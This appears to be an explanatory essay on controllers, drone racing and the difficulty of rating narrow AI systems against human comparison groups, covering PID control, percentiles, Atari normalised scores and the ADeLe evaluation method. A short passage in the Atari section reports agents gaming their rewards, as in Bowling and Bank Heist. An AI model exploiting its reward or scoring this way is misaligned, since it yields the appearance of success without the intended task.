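A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and compares it with the setpoint, the temperature someone has chosen. If the setpoint is 20°C, a simple thermostat might switch the heater on at 19°C and off at 21°C. This is a feedback loop, because the heater warms the room, the thermostat measures the warmer air, and that measurement determines whether the heater stays on. The thermostat doesn't need a weather forecast or a plan of the building, because if an open window cools the room, it measures the drop in temperature.

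A simple thermostat lets the room drift between its two limits. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller can hold it much closer to the setpoint by adjusting the heater's power continuously. According to *Performance assessment and tuning of PID control using TLBO* (2021), PID is the most widely used control method in industry. Its formula is

u = Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e),

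where u is the controller's output and e is the error, meaning the setpoint minus the measured value. The first term responds to the present error. The second responds to past error, so it keeps pushing if the temperature stays slightly too low. The third reduces the power as the temperature rises quickly towards the setpoint. Engineers tune the controller by choosing the three constants Kp, Ki and Kd.

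Suppose an oven should be at 180°C but is at 170°C. The error is 10 degrees, it has added up to 60 degree-minutes so far, and it is shrinking by 4 degrees a minute. If the constants are 3, 0.2 and 2, the output is

3 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 + 2 × (−4) = 30 + 12 − 8 = 34,

so the heater runs at 34% of full power. A moment later the controller repeats the calculation with a new measurement.

### Two controllers and several measures

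Engineers want a controller to keep the error small, but they also care about how the temperature gets to the setpoint. Overshoot is how far the temperature goes past the setpoint. Settling time is how long it takes to get close and stay there. The integral squared error adds up the square of the error over time, so large errors count heavily.

The table compares two controllers that each heat an oven by 100 degrees. The figures come from the standard equations for an idealised loop. Controller A is lightly damped, and Controller B has just enough damping to prevent overshoot.

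| Measure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to come within 10 degrees | 2.1 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| Overshoot | 16 degrees | none |
| Time to stay within 2 degrees | 8.1 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Integral squared error (degrees² × minutes) | 10,000 | 12,500 |

Controller A gets close to the target sooner and has the smaller total error. Controller B settles sooner and never overshoots, so it is the only choice for a process that 16 extra degrees would ruin.

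Energy use and wear can change the order again. *Comparison of control strategies for the temperature control of a refrigeration system* (2018) tested ordinary PID controllers against PID controllers based on an internal model of the process. The model-based controllers used more control action in one of the two loops but did better on the other measures and on the overall score, a weighted combination of all the measures. The benchmark's creators chose the weights and did not disclose them to users, so outsiders could not check whether a heavier penalty for control action would have reversed the result.

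Stability, the most basic requirement, means that the effects of a disturbance die away instead of growing. A controller that is stable when tested can become unstable when the equipment ages or the load changes. *Sensitivity integrals and related inequalities for process control systems* (2019) points out that the usual error measures don't formally show how sensitive a loop is to such changes.

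A percentile for a controller would therefore need a scoring rule, as one for a spell checker does. It would also need people to compare the controller with, and such people exist for some control tasks.

### Racing drones against champion pilots

Drone racing is a control task with human world champions. Pilots wear goggles that show video from the drone's camera and steer the drone through a series of gates, sometimes at more than 100 km/h. In 2022 Swift, an autonomous drone developed at the University of Zurich, became the first to beat human champions in head-to-head races.

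*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone-racing system with two main parts. The first estimates the drone's position and speed from a camera and motion sensors, using a neural network to find the corners of the gates. The second is a small neural network that turns this estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. The team trained this second network by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding it for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view. They then used data from real flights to make the simulator more realistic and trained the network further.

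Three champions practised on the track for a week before racing Swift. It beat Alex Vanover in five of nine races, Thomas Bitmatta in four of seven and Marvin Schaepper in six of nine. Swift's best time was half a second faster than the best human time.

That makes 15 wins in 25 races. If Swift and the champions were evenly matched, Swift would do at least that well about one time in five, so the races show that it was at the champions' level but not that it was clearly better. Of its ten losses, only two were due to slower flying, and in the other eight it hit a gate or the other drone.

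Swift's developers also chose the track and the equipment. TU Delft contrasts this with the race its own drone won in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where the organisers supplied the drones and designed the track. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes that drone's system, which used a single camera and motion sensors. The drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, with times of 17.18 and 16.59 seconds in the first two rounds. No human in the tournament recorded a time below 19 seconds. The organisers' results show no time for either side in the final.

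The Delft team had trained several control networks and found that the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable took about 23 seconds and completed 88% of its 43 flights. Another took about 17 seconds and completed five of seven flights. An overloaded motion sensor caused both crashes, and the team later corrected for this. The team used its fastest networks against the pilots because the most reliable one would have been slower than the best humans. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, MonoRace came third because it could not detect other drones and flew into one.

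A human won the next final, in January 2026. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Minchan Kim, a South Korean pilot, beat TII Racing's drone by five heats to four. The drone was often faster, but it hit a gate in the last heat and couldn't recover. A researcher on the losing team said that Kim had fallen too but carried on. Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI* adds that autonomous drones set new speed benchmarks at the same event.

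The best racing drones have a good claim to be Superhuman on DeepMind's scale if speed is the only measure. Kim's win in January counts against that rating when the measure is winning races, though one 5–4 match is weak evidence about which side is stronger. Headlines aren't a reliable guide either, since *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) covered the 2025 victory in October 2026, nine months after Kim's win.

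Autonomous racing cars are easier to place on the scale because they can be compared with human drivers. Maher (2026) reports in *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* that the cars are a few seconds behind human pace and have not yet caught up with the best drivers.

### Tasks that are too fast for people

A drone's advantage comes partly from its faster reactions. Kaufmann and colleagues put the delay between sensing and acting at 40 milliseconds for Swift and an average of 220 milliseconds for expert pilots. A person can partly make up for the longer delay in a race by planning ahead, but in some other tasks it makes human success impossible.

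Most aircraft tend to return to steady flight after a gust, but designers make some fighters aerodynamically unstable, partly so the aircraft can turn more sharply. If a gust pushes the nose of one of these fighters up, the airflow pushes it up further, so a computer has to make constant corrections. If a deviation doubles every 150 milliseconds, it reaches 1.2 times its original size after 40 milliseconds and 2.8 times after 220 milliseconds, when the pilot is only beginning to respond. The pilot still decides where the aircraft goes, but keeping it stable is a separate task that no human does unaided.

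Systems that control fusion plasmas can act even faster. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. Tall plasmas produce better conditions for fusion, but they tend to slide up or down into the wall. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had controlled the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne, sending new commands 10,000 times a second. At that rate, it would send 2,200 sets of commands in the time an expert drone pilot takes to react once.

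Both controllers would be Superhuman, but, as with AlphaFold, comparing them with people who can't do the task shows little about how well the controllers do it.

### Tasks that nobody practises

Most controllers do routine work, such as keeping the water in a tank at the right level. A careful person watching a gauge and turning a valve might do this as well as an automatic controller for ten minutes, but probably not for a whole night, and nobody has much reason to run the comparison.

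Factories compare a process with the limits that its product must meet. One common measure is the process capability index:

Cpk = (distance from the average to the nearer limit) / (3 × standard deviation).

Suppose a product's moisture must stay between 18% and 20%. If it averages 19% with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, Cpk is 1 / 0.75, or 1.33. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) gives a value above 1.33 as the usual benchmark for a capable process. The paper compares a proposed controller's predicted results with a plant's records for 16 batches. In those records, the median Cpk for moisture was well below 1.

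The Cpk index can be calculated even if no human has ever tried the task. But it depends on the limits, so the Cpk of the same process doubles if the customer accepts moisture between 17% and 21%. It also doesn't show whether a better controller is possible.

### When a controller counts as AI

DeepMind's scale can include control systems. Morris and colleagues limit its general column to non-physical tasks, but the narrow column has no such limit and can include self-driving cars. A controller's place on the scale can still depend on the people it is compared with, as well as on its performance.

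Calculators and compilers are at Level 0 because they are not AI, and simple rule-based systems are at Level 1. A thermostat follows a rule, such as "switch on below 19 degrees", so it could belong at either level. Morris and colleagues don't provide a test for deciding which.

If a thermostat is not AI, neither is a PID controller, however well it works. Engineers used conventional control software to stabilise fighter jets decades before modern neural networks were available. That software would be rated Level 0, below Siri, even though no pilot could do its job.

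Morris and colleagues' first principle for defining AGI is to focus on "capabilities, not processes", meaning what a system can do rather than how it does it. This principle is hard to apply at the bottom of the scale. Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to copy a PID controller so closely that their outputs never differ. The two have the same capabilities, but most people would call the network AI, so it would be eligible for Levels 1 to 5 while the controller stayed at Level 0.

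Something similar has happened with racing drones. Swift's neural network chose the thrust and rotation, and a conventional flight controller turned these into motor commands. MonoRace's network commands the motors directly, so its AI includes a job that was outside the AI in Swift.

European Union lawmakers have drawn the boundary differently. The preamble to their AI Act excludes systems that carry out operations automatically using rules defined only by people. A thermostat would fall outside the law's definition, and SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that moved simulated blocks in response to typed instructions, probably would too. DeepMind's table gives SHRDLU as an example of Level 1.

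### The Harris index

Engineers also have a way to compare a controller with the best possible one. The Harris index, which dates from 1989, measures how much a controlled quantity varies. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the index is

η = (lowest achievable output variance) / (actual output variance).

A value of 1 means that no feedback controller could reduce the variance further, and a value near 0 means that the best possible one would remove most of it. If the lowest achievable variance is 0.5 and the actual variance is 2.0, the index is 0.5 / 2.0, or 0.25. The best possible controller would then cut the variance to a quarter and halve the typical deviation.

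The lowest achievable variance isn't zero, because corrections take time to work. If a valve is upstream of a sensor, turning the valve doesn't affect the measurement until the liquid has travelled between them, a delay called the dead time. The controller can't prevent disturbances from reaching the sensor during this delay.

To calculate the lowest variance, engineers fit a statistical model to a record of normal operation. The model treats each measurement as the combined effect of recent random shocks. Suppose each shock has a variance of 0.4, adds its full size to the output at first and half its size one measurement later. It may continue to have effects after that. If the dead time is two measurements, the controller can influence only those later effects. The unavoidable variance is

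(1² + 0.5²) × 0.4 = 0.5,

which is the figure in the example above.

The calculation needs only the operating record and the dead time, so engineers don't have to build the ideal controller or interrupt production. But a wrong dead time gives a wrong index. If half the shock remains at the next measurement and the engineer assumes a dead time of three measurements instead of two, the lowest variance becomes 0.6 and the index rises to 0.30. A conference review that Roche co-wrote covers ways to estimate dead time from operating data. *Loop Performance Diagnostics*, a manual for industrial monitoring software, recommends the index for fast control loops with a good estimate of the dead time. The basic method also assumes that the process is roughly linear, so that doubling a correction roughly doubles its effect.

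A sensible engineer may prefer a controller with an index well below a perfect 1, because reaching the lowest variance often requires large, abrupt corrections that wear out valves and waste energy. Some later versions of the index take control effort into account, but someone then has to decide how much effort a given reduction in variance is worth, as in the refrigeration benchmark.

Even so, the index doesn't require finding skilled people, because a controller's score doesn't depend on how many people practise the task.

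### Whether chess and spelling have a usable optimum

The Harris index rates some controllers by their distance from the best possible performance, which can be calculated even if nobody has achieved it. Rating every narrow system this way would be convenient, but the best possible performance isn't always known. Every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play, but for most positions nobody knows which.

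The endgame is the exception, because computers have worked out the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, apart from some rare ones in which castling is still possible. A tester could therefore measure how often an engine throws away a win or a draw in these positions. This would reveal little about how it plays with most of the pieces still on the board.

For the rest of the game, a tester could use a strong engine such as Stockfish as a substitute for perfect play, as chess websites do when they give players an accuracy score. This works well for club players, who make many mistakes that Stockfish can detect. It can't measure how far Stockfish is from perfection, because the test would compare Stockfish's moves with Stockfish's own choices.

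Solving chess wouldn't fully solve the problem. Many experts expect perfect play to lead to a draw. If they are right, a program that chose at random among the moves that preserve the draw would never lose or make a mistake by this standard. It would be closer to the optimum than Stockfish, but it might draw with players whom Stockfish would beat by setting them difficult problems.

The difficulty with spelling is agreeing on the optimum. Every dictionary treats "recieve" as an error, so a perfect score is possible for many non-words. But "judgement" and "judgment" are both acceptable, and careful writers disagree about whether "data" should take a singular verb. Ten experts rarely agree on a single correction for a whole sentence.

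A publisher can settle many of these disputes by choosing a dictionary and a style guide. A tester can then count how often a checker departs from them and report how far it falls short of a perfect score. But that score applies only to the publisher's rules, and a checker that gets everything right for one newspaper could lose marks at another that prefers "judgment" to "judgement".

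## Comparing ranks and scores across different tasks

Suppose one tester rates a program Expert at finding errors in newspaper articles, scored by F0.5 and compared with professional proofreaders. Another rates a program Exceptional at blitz chess, compared with tournament players. Both entries are complete because they name the task, the scoring rule and the comparison group. The stronger conclusion of the objection to narrow ratings is that the two levels still don't belong on one scale. Whether that is right depends on what kind of number a percentile is.

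### What a percentile keeps and what it discards

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by how much information their numbers carry. In *Measurement, and interadjective comparisons*, van Rooij explains that one way to tell these types apart is by how much someone could change the numbers without losing or adding information.

| Type of scale | What the numbers show | Harmless changes | Examples |
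|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | order only | any change that keeps the order | finishing places in a race |
| Interval | order and the size of differences | multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | degrees Celsius, Elo ratings |
| Ratio | order, differences and ratios | multiplying by a positive number | length, duration |

Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30°C are equally spaced, and so are their Fahrenheit equivalents, 50, 68 and 86. But 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, since 68 is not twice 50. Similarly, only the difference between two Elo ratings matters, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. By contrast, a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit. Stevens also had a nominal type, in which numbers are only labels, and SAE International describes its driving levels as nominal.

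Percentiles form a ratio scale when used to count people, because a program at the 90th percentile matches or beats twice as many people as one at the 45th. They are only ordinal when used to measure skill, because they don't measure how much better one performer is than another. For example, if a program finds 80 errors and ten of 100 proofreaders find more, the program is at the 90th percentile whether those ten found 81 or 99 errors each.

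Equal steps in percentile therefore aren't equal steps in skill. If skill follows a normal distribution, going from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes a quarter of a standard deviation, while going from the 89th to the 99th takes 1.1 standard deviations.

DeepMind's levels are spaced still more unevenly. On the same assumption, the threshold for Expert is 1.3 standard deviations above that for Competent, and the threshold for Exceptional is another 1.0 higher. The distance from the Exceptional threshold to the best person is about 0.9 standard deviations if 1,000 people practise the task and 2.5 if a million do. Calling Grammarly "two levels below" Stockfish subtracts one ordinal number from another, which shows only that the scale has one level between them.

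A tester could report standard deviations instead of percentiles, which would preserve distances between scores within a task. But the unit would be the spread of ability among the people who practise that task. If professional proofreaders were all about equally good, a program that found one more error than the average might score several standard deviations above it.

### The case for comparing ranks

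People often compare unlike things and usually understand each other. In *A universal scale of comparison*, the linguist Alan Bale (2008) proposes a theory of how they do it. He separates direct comparisons, such as "Seymour is taller than he is wide", from indirect ones, such as "Esme is more beautiful than Einstein is intelligent". Height and width share a unit, so a tape measure can settle the direct comparison, but beauty and intelligence have no common unit. English still uses "more" or "-er" for both kinds, and Bale found the same pattern in Italian, German, Romanian and Quebec French.

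His explanation is that speakers compare positions. They rank everyone in a group for beauty and everyone for intelligence, then turn each position into a fraction between 0 and 1:

position = (number of levels at or below the person's own) / (number of levels in the group).

In Bale's example, a committee has ten members who all differ in beauty and in intelligence. Betty is the second most beautiful, so her position is 9/10. Heather is the fifth most intelligent, so hers is 6/10. This makes it true that Betty is more beautiful for a committee member than Heather is intelligent. But Betty is only eighth in intelligence, at 3/10, and Evelin is fifth in beauty, at 6/10, so it is false that Betty is more intelligent for a committee member than Evelin is beautiful. Bale reports that most speakers agree with both judgments.

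The phrase "for a committee member" specifies the reference population, and such phrases can turn a direct comparison into an indirect one. Suppose Seymour is five feet tall, which is average for a boy in his group, and four feet wide, which is far above average. He is taller than he is wide, but he is not taller for a boy than he is wide for a boy.

This is the best argument for putting narrow ratings on one scale. "Stockfish is better for a chess player than Grammarly is for a proofreader" is an ordinary English sentence that makes an indirect comparison in Bale's sense. Given a group of chess players and a group of proofreaders, a tester could find out whether it is true without a unit that measures both chess and proofreading.

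Bale's fraction resembles a percentile, but it counts levels instead of people. Suppose 98 of 100 proofreaders score 60, one scores 70 and one scores 80. The proofreader with 70 is on the second of three levels, a position of 67%, but matches or beats 99% of the group. Bale notes that his method needs the groups of tied people to be much smaller than the number of levels, which is not the case here. The percentile is better for ratings because someone hiring a proofreader cares about how many people would do better.

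### Objections to a universal scale

Van Rooij argues that Bale's method works only in limited circumstances. The fraction it uses needs a finite number of levels, with a top and a bottom, but properties like tallness have no highest degree. This limit matters for a theory of language but hardly affects percentiles, because a tester always compares a program with a finite group of people.

Van Rooij also objects that Bale's fractions contain more information than the committee's rankings, because the rankings are ordinal while fractions form a ratio scale. Since 9/10 is three times 3/10, it seems to follow that Betty is three times as beautiful as she is intelligent, which hardly anyone would say. He accepts that this problem is less serious if the fractions measure relative position from the start. Betty can be three times as high in one ranking as in the other, but that does not compare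 amounts of beauty and intelligence, just as a percentile does not measure an amount of skill.

Economists similarly disagree about whether one person can gain more from something than another person. Van Rooij points out that "this action is more useful for John than that one is for Mary" has the same structure as Bale's sentences. Many economists think such statements make sense, but almost none would accept that one action is five times as useful for John as another is for Mary.

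Van Rooij uses their methods to work out what a comparison across properties requires. Suppose a tester gives a chess program 7 points and a spell checker 5. If chess and spelling have separate ordinal scales, another tester can add 10 to every spelling score, because that keeps the spell checkers in the same order. The spell checker then leads 15 to 7. The comparison across tasks is safe only if every permitted change applies to both tasks at once. He calls a scale with this property "co-ordinal".

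Someone still has to justify the original 7 and 5. For properties as different as tallness and wisdom, he thinks such numbers "don't seem to represent much" outside a particular context. Percentiles are justified, but only for comparing how many people each program beat. Adding 10 to the spelling percentiles would misreport that number.

It sounds odd to say that one book is heavier than another is old, even though anyone could rank a library's books by weight and by age. In *Incommensurability*, Doetjes collected real examples in English and Dutch and concluded that the two properties need some link, either in their meanings or in the context. One of her examples describes some peaches as being as juicy and aromatic as they were heavy. Weight and juiciness aren't a familiar pair like looks and brains, but here both are reasons to buy the peaches. Often the link is a decision or an explanation.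 In an example from Bale, if a woman marries poor but funny Ben instead of rich but boring Steve, then Ben must be funnier than Steve is rich.

Chess and proofreading have no such link by themselves, but the purpose of a comparison can supply one. A company deciding which of two jobs to automate first might reasonably ask whether its software is better for a translator than for a bookkeeper. The comparison is much less useful in a table of AI progress, unless readers agree on what the programs should be progressing towards.

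Doetjes, Constantinescu and Součková (2011), in *A Neo-Kleinian Approach to Comparatives*, explain these sentences without a universal scale. They start from words such as "quite", "very" and "extremely", which keep the same order whatever adjective follows them. If Steve is very rich, Ben has to be extremely funny for the sentence to be true. DeepMind's labels can work the same way. "Expert" and "Exceptional" keep their order for every task, so a program that is Exceptional at chess outranks one that is only Expert at proofreading. This ranking requires no common unit of skill, but it doesn't define a distance between the labels.

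Full ratings can be compared across tasks as standings, because "matches or beats more of the people who do this" means the same for chess as for proofreading. The stronger conclusion therefore goes too far if it means that no comparison is possible. But full ratings cannot be compared as amounts of skill or achievement unless someone can show that equal standings in different fields reflect equal achievement.

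### Equal grades in different school subjects

Education researchers have studied that question for decades, because universities and employers treat an A in one subject as equal to an A in another. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the guideline for A levels, the exams that pupils in England take at about 18, was to give an A to roughly the top 10% of candidates in each subject. The cut-off for an A was therefore near the 90th percentile, the same as for Expert. But pupils choose their A levels, so if the strongest pupils tend to choose physics, reaching the top tenth is harder in physics than in a subject that attracts weaker candidates.

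One way to check is to compare the grades of pupils who take both subjects. Suppose 1,000 pupils sit physics and drama, and average a C in physics and a B in drama. By this method, physics is one grade harder. Robert Coe and colleagues at Durham University used several statistical methods, including comparisons of this kind, in *Relative difficulty of examinations in different subjects* (2008). They found that the science A levels were consistently among the hardest, roughly a grade harder than subjects such as drama and media studies.

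Critics accept that such differences exist but dispute what they mean. The 1,000 pupils may have had better drama teachers, worked harder at drama or liked it more. They may also be unusual, since most people who take physics don't take drama. The grades alone aren't enough to tell whether a one-grade gap comes from the exams, the teaching or the pupils.

Coe replied in *Comparability of GCSE examinations in different subjects* (2008), which covered 34 of the subjects that pupils in England take at about 16. He argued that a comparison needs a "linking construct", something that both exams measure to some extent, such as general academic ability. Physics is then harder than drama if a given grade in physics indicates more of that ability than the same grade in drama. This definition makes the claim clear but also limits it. Someone who thinks a drama exam should measure acting has no reason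 to mark it more severely just because some good actors are weak at other subjects.

"Equal" can therefore mean at least three things. Two grades might be equal because the same share of candidates gets them, because experienced examiners judge the work required to be equally good, or because they indicate the same general ability. A university predicting how applicants will do on a degree course may prefer the last meaning, while a drama teacher will probably care more about the quality of the work. No adjustment to the grades can make them equal in all three ways unless the candidates and subjects are very similar.

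England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has made only limited adjustments. In 2018 it decided not to bring A level grading in sciences and languages into line with other subjects. A year later it decided to make French and German grading more generous in the exams taken at 16, bringing it closer to Spanish. Comparing these three subjects is easier to defend because all three exams test reading, writing, listening and speaking in a foreign language.

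Narrow AI ratings are harder to compare across tasks than school grades. Many pupils take several subjects, but Stockfish and a spell checker have no task in common. The only link is through people who do both tasks. A tester could find proofreaders who also play in chess tournaments and compare their standing in each group. If they were typically at the 60th percentile among proofreaders and the 30th among chess players, the chess players might be the stronger field, or these people might simply spend far more time proofreading than playing chess. Chess and proofreading also have much less in common than French and German, so even a good estimate of the two fields' relative strength would show little about what an Expert rating in each is worth.

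### Atari games and the choice of a human score

Another way to compare unlike things is to measure each against a standard for its own kind. Doetjes discusses the claim that the Sears Tower is as tall as the San Francisco Bay Bridge is long. The tower is 527 metres tall and the bridge 5,920 metres long, so the claim is absurd as a direct comparison. It makes sense if the tower exceeds the usual height of a building by a similar proportion as the bridge exceeds the usual length of a bridge.

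AI researchers did something similar with video games. The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, lets programs play more than 60 games from the Atari 2600 console. The points can't be averaged directly, because a game of Pong ends with a score between −21 and 21, while a score in Chopper Command can reach 999,900. Researchers therefore used a normalised score, which rescales each game's points between random play and a human result:

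normalised score = (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

Random play gets 0% and the human gets 100%. For many years the human score came from a games tester, and "human-level" meant 100% or more. Because the formula cancels out each game's zero point and unit, doubling all of a game's points or adding 1,000 to them would not change the normalised scores.

The formula's result still depends on which human is chosen. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the human world records for 58 of the games into the usual formula. The median record was about 4,400% of the tester's score. Rainbow, a program that combined six improvements to DeepMind's deep Q-network, had a median of about 200% against the tester. When they replaced the tester's scores with the records, its median fell to 4.2%, and it beat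 the record in only two games.

Breakout shows how this works for a single game. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, lists 1.7 points for random play, 30.5 for the tester and 417.5 for Rainbow. Against the tester, Rainbow's normalised score is

(417.5 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 415.8 / 28.8 = 14.4, or 1,440%.

The world record is 864, so Rainbow's score against the record is 415.8 / 862.3, or 48%. Readers need both percentages to see that Rainbow was much better than the tester and about halfway to the best human result.

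Low scores against the records often reflected real weaknesses. Rainbow's training capped every reward at one point, so in Bowling it learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. In Bank Heist, similar programs learned that a bonus reappeared whenever they changed level, and kept collecting it until time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues conclude that earlier claims of superhuman play were misleading. This is right if superhuman means better than the best person, as it does on DeepMind's scale. The tester's score was still a useful reference point in the early years, when programs often scored close to it and nearly all would have scored close to zero if measured against the records.

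The test conditions also affected the results. Atari games are fully predictable, so a program can memorise a winning sequence of moves. To prevent this, testers can make the console repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. Under this and other standard rules, Rainbow's median against the records fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, a drop almost as large as the difference between Rainbow and the much older deep Q-network.

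Different time limits also make scores hard to compare. Some researchers stopped each game after 5 minutes and others after 30. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a good program never dies, the longer limit gives about six times as many points. Several programs had almost identical scores in Atlantis because all of them were still playing when the time ran out. The human records came from games that lasted hours. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow and measured it against those records under three time limits.

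| Time allowed per game | Rainbow's median against the records | Games in which it beat the record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 |
| no limit in practice (100 hours) | 2.83% | 3 |

The median barely changes, but the number of Superhuman ratings rises from none to three. Some of these ratings reflect endurance, because a program that never dies will eventually pass any human score. Fan prefers a limit of 30 minutes because a program can circle forever in some games and because a time limit rewards programs that score quickly. Both are sensible reasons to use the limit when comparing programs with each other, but a percentage of a human record isn't a fair comparison if the human had several hours and the program had 30 minutes.

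Later programs did much better. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the tester in all 57 games of the standard set. *GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) describes a program, GDI-H³, that had a median score of 1,146% against the tester and broke 22 human world records, leaving 35 unbroken. These results are five years old, so they don't show how well AI systems can play Atari games now.

The choice of a human reference score, like the choice of a task, can favour one program, and in 2021 the best program depended on it. DeepMind's MuZero had a much higher median than GDI-H³ when measured against the tester's scores, but a lower one when measured against the records. Fan recommends using the records, and also argues that a superhuman program should learn quickly. GDI-H³ trained on the equivalent of 38 days of continuous play, compared with 52.7 years for Agent57. Both criteria are reasonable, but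 Fan helped to develop GDI-H³, which does well on both.

### How a ranking of two programs can reverse

The choice of human score can also determine in which of two tasks a program appears to be further ahead. Suppose random play scores nothing in both a maze game and a racing game. One program scores 400 in the maze game, where the tester scores 100 and the world record is 10,000. Another program scores 110 in the racing game, where the tester also scores 100 but the record is 120.

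| | Program's score | Tester | Record | Against the tester | Against the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze game | 400 | 100 | 10,000 | 400% | 4% |
| Racing game | 110 | 100 | 120 | 110% | 92% |

The maze program is well ahead of the racing program when both are compared with the tester, but well behind when both are compared with the record. In the maze game, the program scores 400% of the tester's score and the record is 10,000%, so the program reaches 4% of the record. In the racing game, the figures are 110% and 120%, so the program reaches 92%. Both calculations are correct, and the order reverses because the best human's score is 100 times the tester's in the maze game but only 1.2 times the tester's in the racing game.

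Real results can reverse in the same way. The next table combines GDI-H³'s scores from Fan's review with the records that Toromanoff and colleagues collected. In Ms. Pac-Man the player clears a maze while avoiding ghosts, and in Freeway the player gets a chicken across a busy road as often as possible.

| | Random play | Tester | Record | GDI-H³ | Against the tester | Against the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
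| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 290,090 | 11,573 | 170% | 4% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 38 | 34 | 115% | 89% |

Measured against the tester, GDI-H³ was better at Ms. Pac-Man. Measured against the record, it was far better at Freeway.

A percentile uses everyone's score, so it avoids the choice between the tester and the record as a baseline. But the ranking it gives may match the ranking from either one. Suppose 1,000 people play each of the imaginary games. If 300 score above 400 in the maze game and five score above 110 in the racing game, the maze program is at the 70th percentile and the racing program is at the 99.5th. If those counts are swapped, so are the percentiles. A normalised score below the world record therefore doesn't determine a program's DeepMind level.

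Normalised scores also depend on the assumption that the points form at least an interval scale. Suppose the maze game displayed the square root of each score. The tester would have 10 points, the program 20 and the record holder 100. The program's score would fall from 400% to 200% of the tester's and rise from 4% to 20% of the record, although nobody had played differently. Its percentile would stay the same, because taking square roots doesn't change the order of the scores.

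This is a good reason to prefer ranks when points mean nothing outside the game. But when the units do mean something, as with a drone's lap time in seconds or the number of errors a proofreader misses, a percentile discards information that users need. For example, a newspaper can't estimate the cost of a proofreader's drop from the 95th percentile to the 90th without first finding out how many extra misprints that means.

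## Scales built on difficulty and human working time

An editor can learn from a percentile how many proofreaders a program beats, but not which mistakes it can catch. Some researchers therefore grade problems by difficulty and rate a system by the hardest grade it can handle. Two related projects do this for written questions, and a third grades tasks by how long a skilled person needs to finish them.

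### Grading the questions first

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that grades every question on 18 demands. Eleven are abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe. Five are branches of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two are how unusual the question is and its "volume", which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer it.

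Each demand has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 to "5 or above" and gives three sample questions for each. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To say where Sally will look for the marble, a person has to realise that she holds a false belief. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Bs are Cs might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.

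Paying people to grade thousands of questions 18 times each would be expensive, so the team had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests of AI. Five people also graded a sample and agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's grades correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average, where 1 would mean that both put the questions in the same order.

A tester can then give the questions to another AI system and estimate its ability for each demand. For natural science, for example, the tester keeps only the questions on which no other demand has a higher level, so a failure probably reflects a lack of scientific knowledge rather than, say, weak logic. The system's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should answer most level 3 questions correctly and fewer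 than half of those at level 5.

This estimate is much less sensitive to the mix of cases than an ordinary score. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that Llama's score would fall below 40% if a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would be the same. The estimate also wouldn't change if a hundred better models came out the next day, whereas Llama's percentile among models would drop.

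### Predicting success on new questions

The grades also make it possible to predict failures. Suppose a system's abilities on four demands are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's levels are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 on the second demand and the system has only level 2.

Zhou and colleagues tested such predictions on 15 language models. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the question's 18 levels and the difficulty of guessing the answer. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

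The simple program scored 84% on questions from familiar tasks, 81% on tasks left out of the training, and 75% on whole tests left out. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' wording scored 84% on familiar tasks and 79% on new ones. It took 300 hours to train for each system, while the simple program took four seconds.

These are good results for 18 grades that people can read and dispute. The results are weaker for the strongest models, partly because the test had too few questions that those models usually failed. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 15, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and its estimated abilities in some areas were above 5, where the rubrics stop. Models have since improved a great deal, so the test would need harder questions to locate their 50% points.

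The team fixed its list of demands in advance. Psychologists often use statistics to find groups of questions on which the same people do well, then treat each group as an ability. Zhou and colleagues point out that for AI, the groups change whenever new models are added to the sample. The *ADELE technical blog* defends a predefined list because all cognitive tasks may share a moderate number of foundational capabilities. That is plausible, but people still chose the 18 demands and worded each level.

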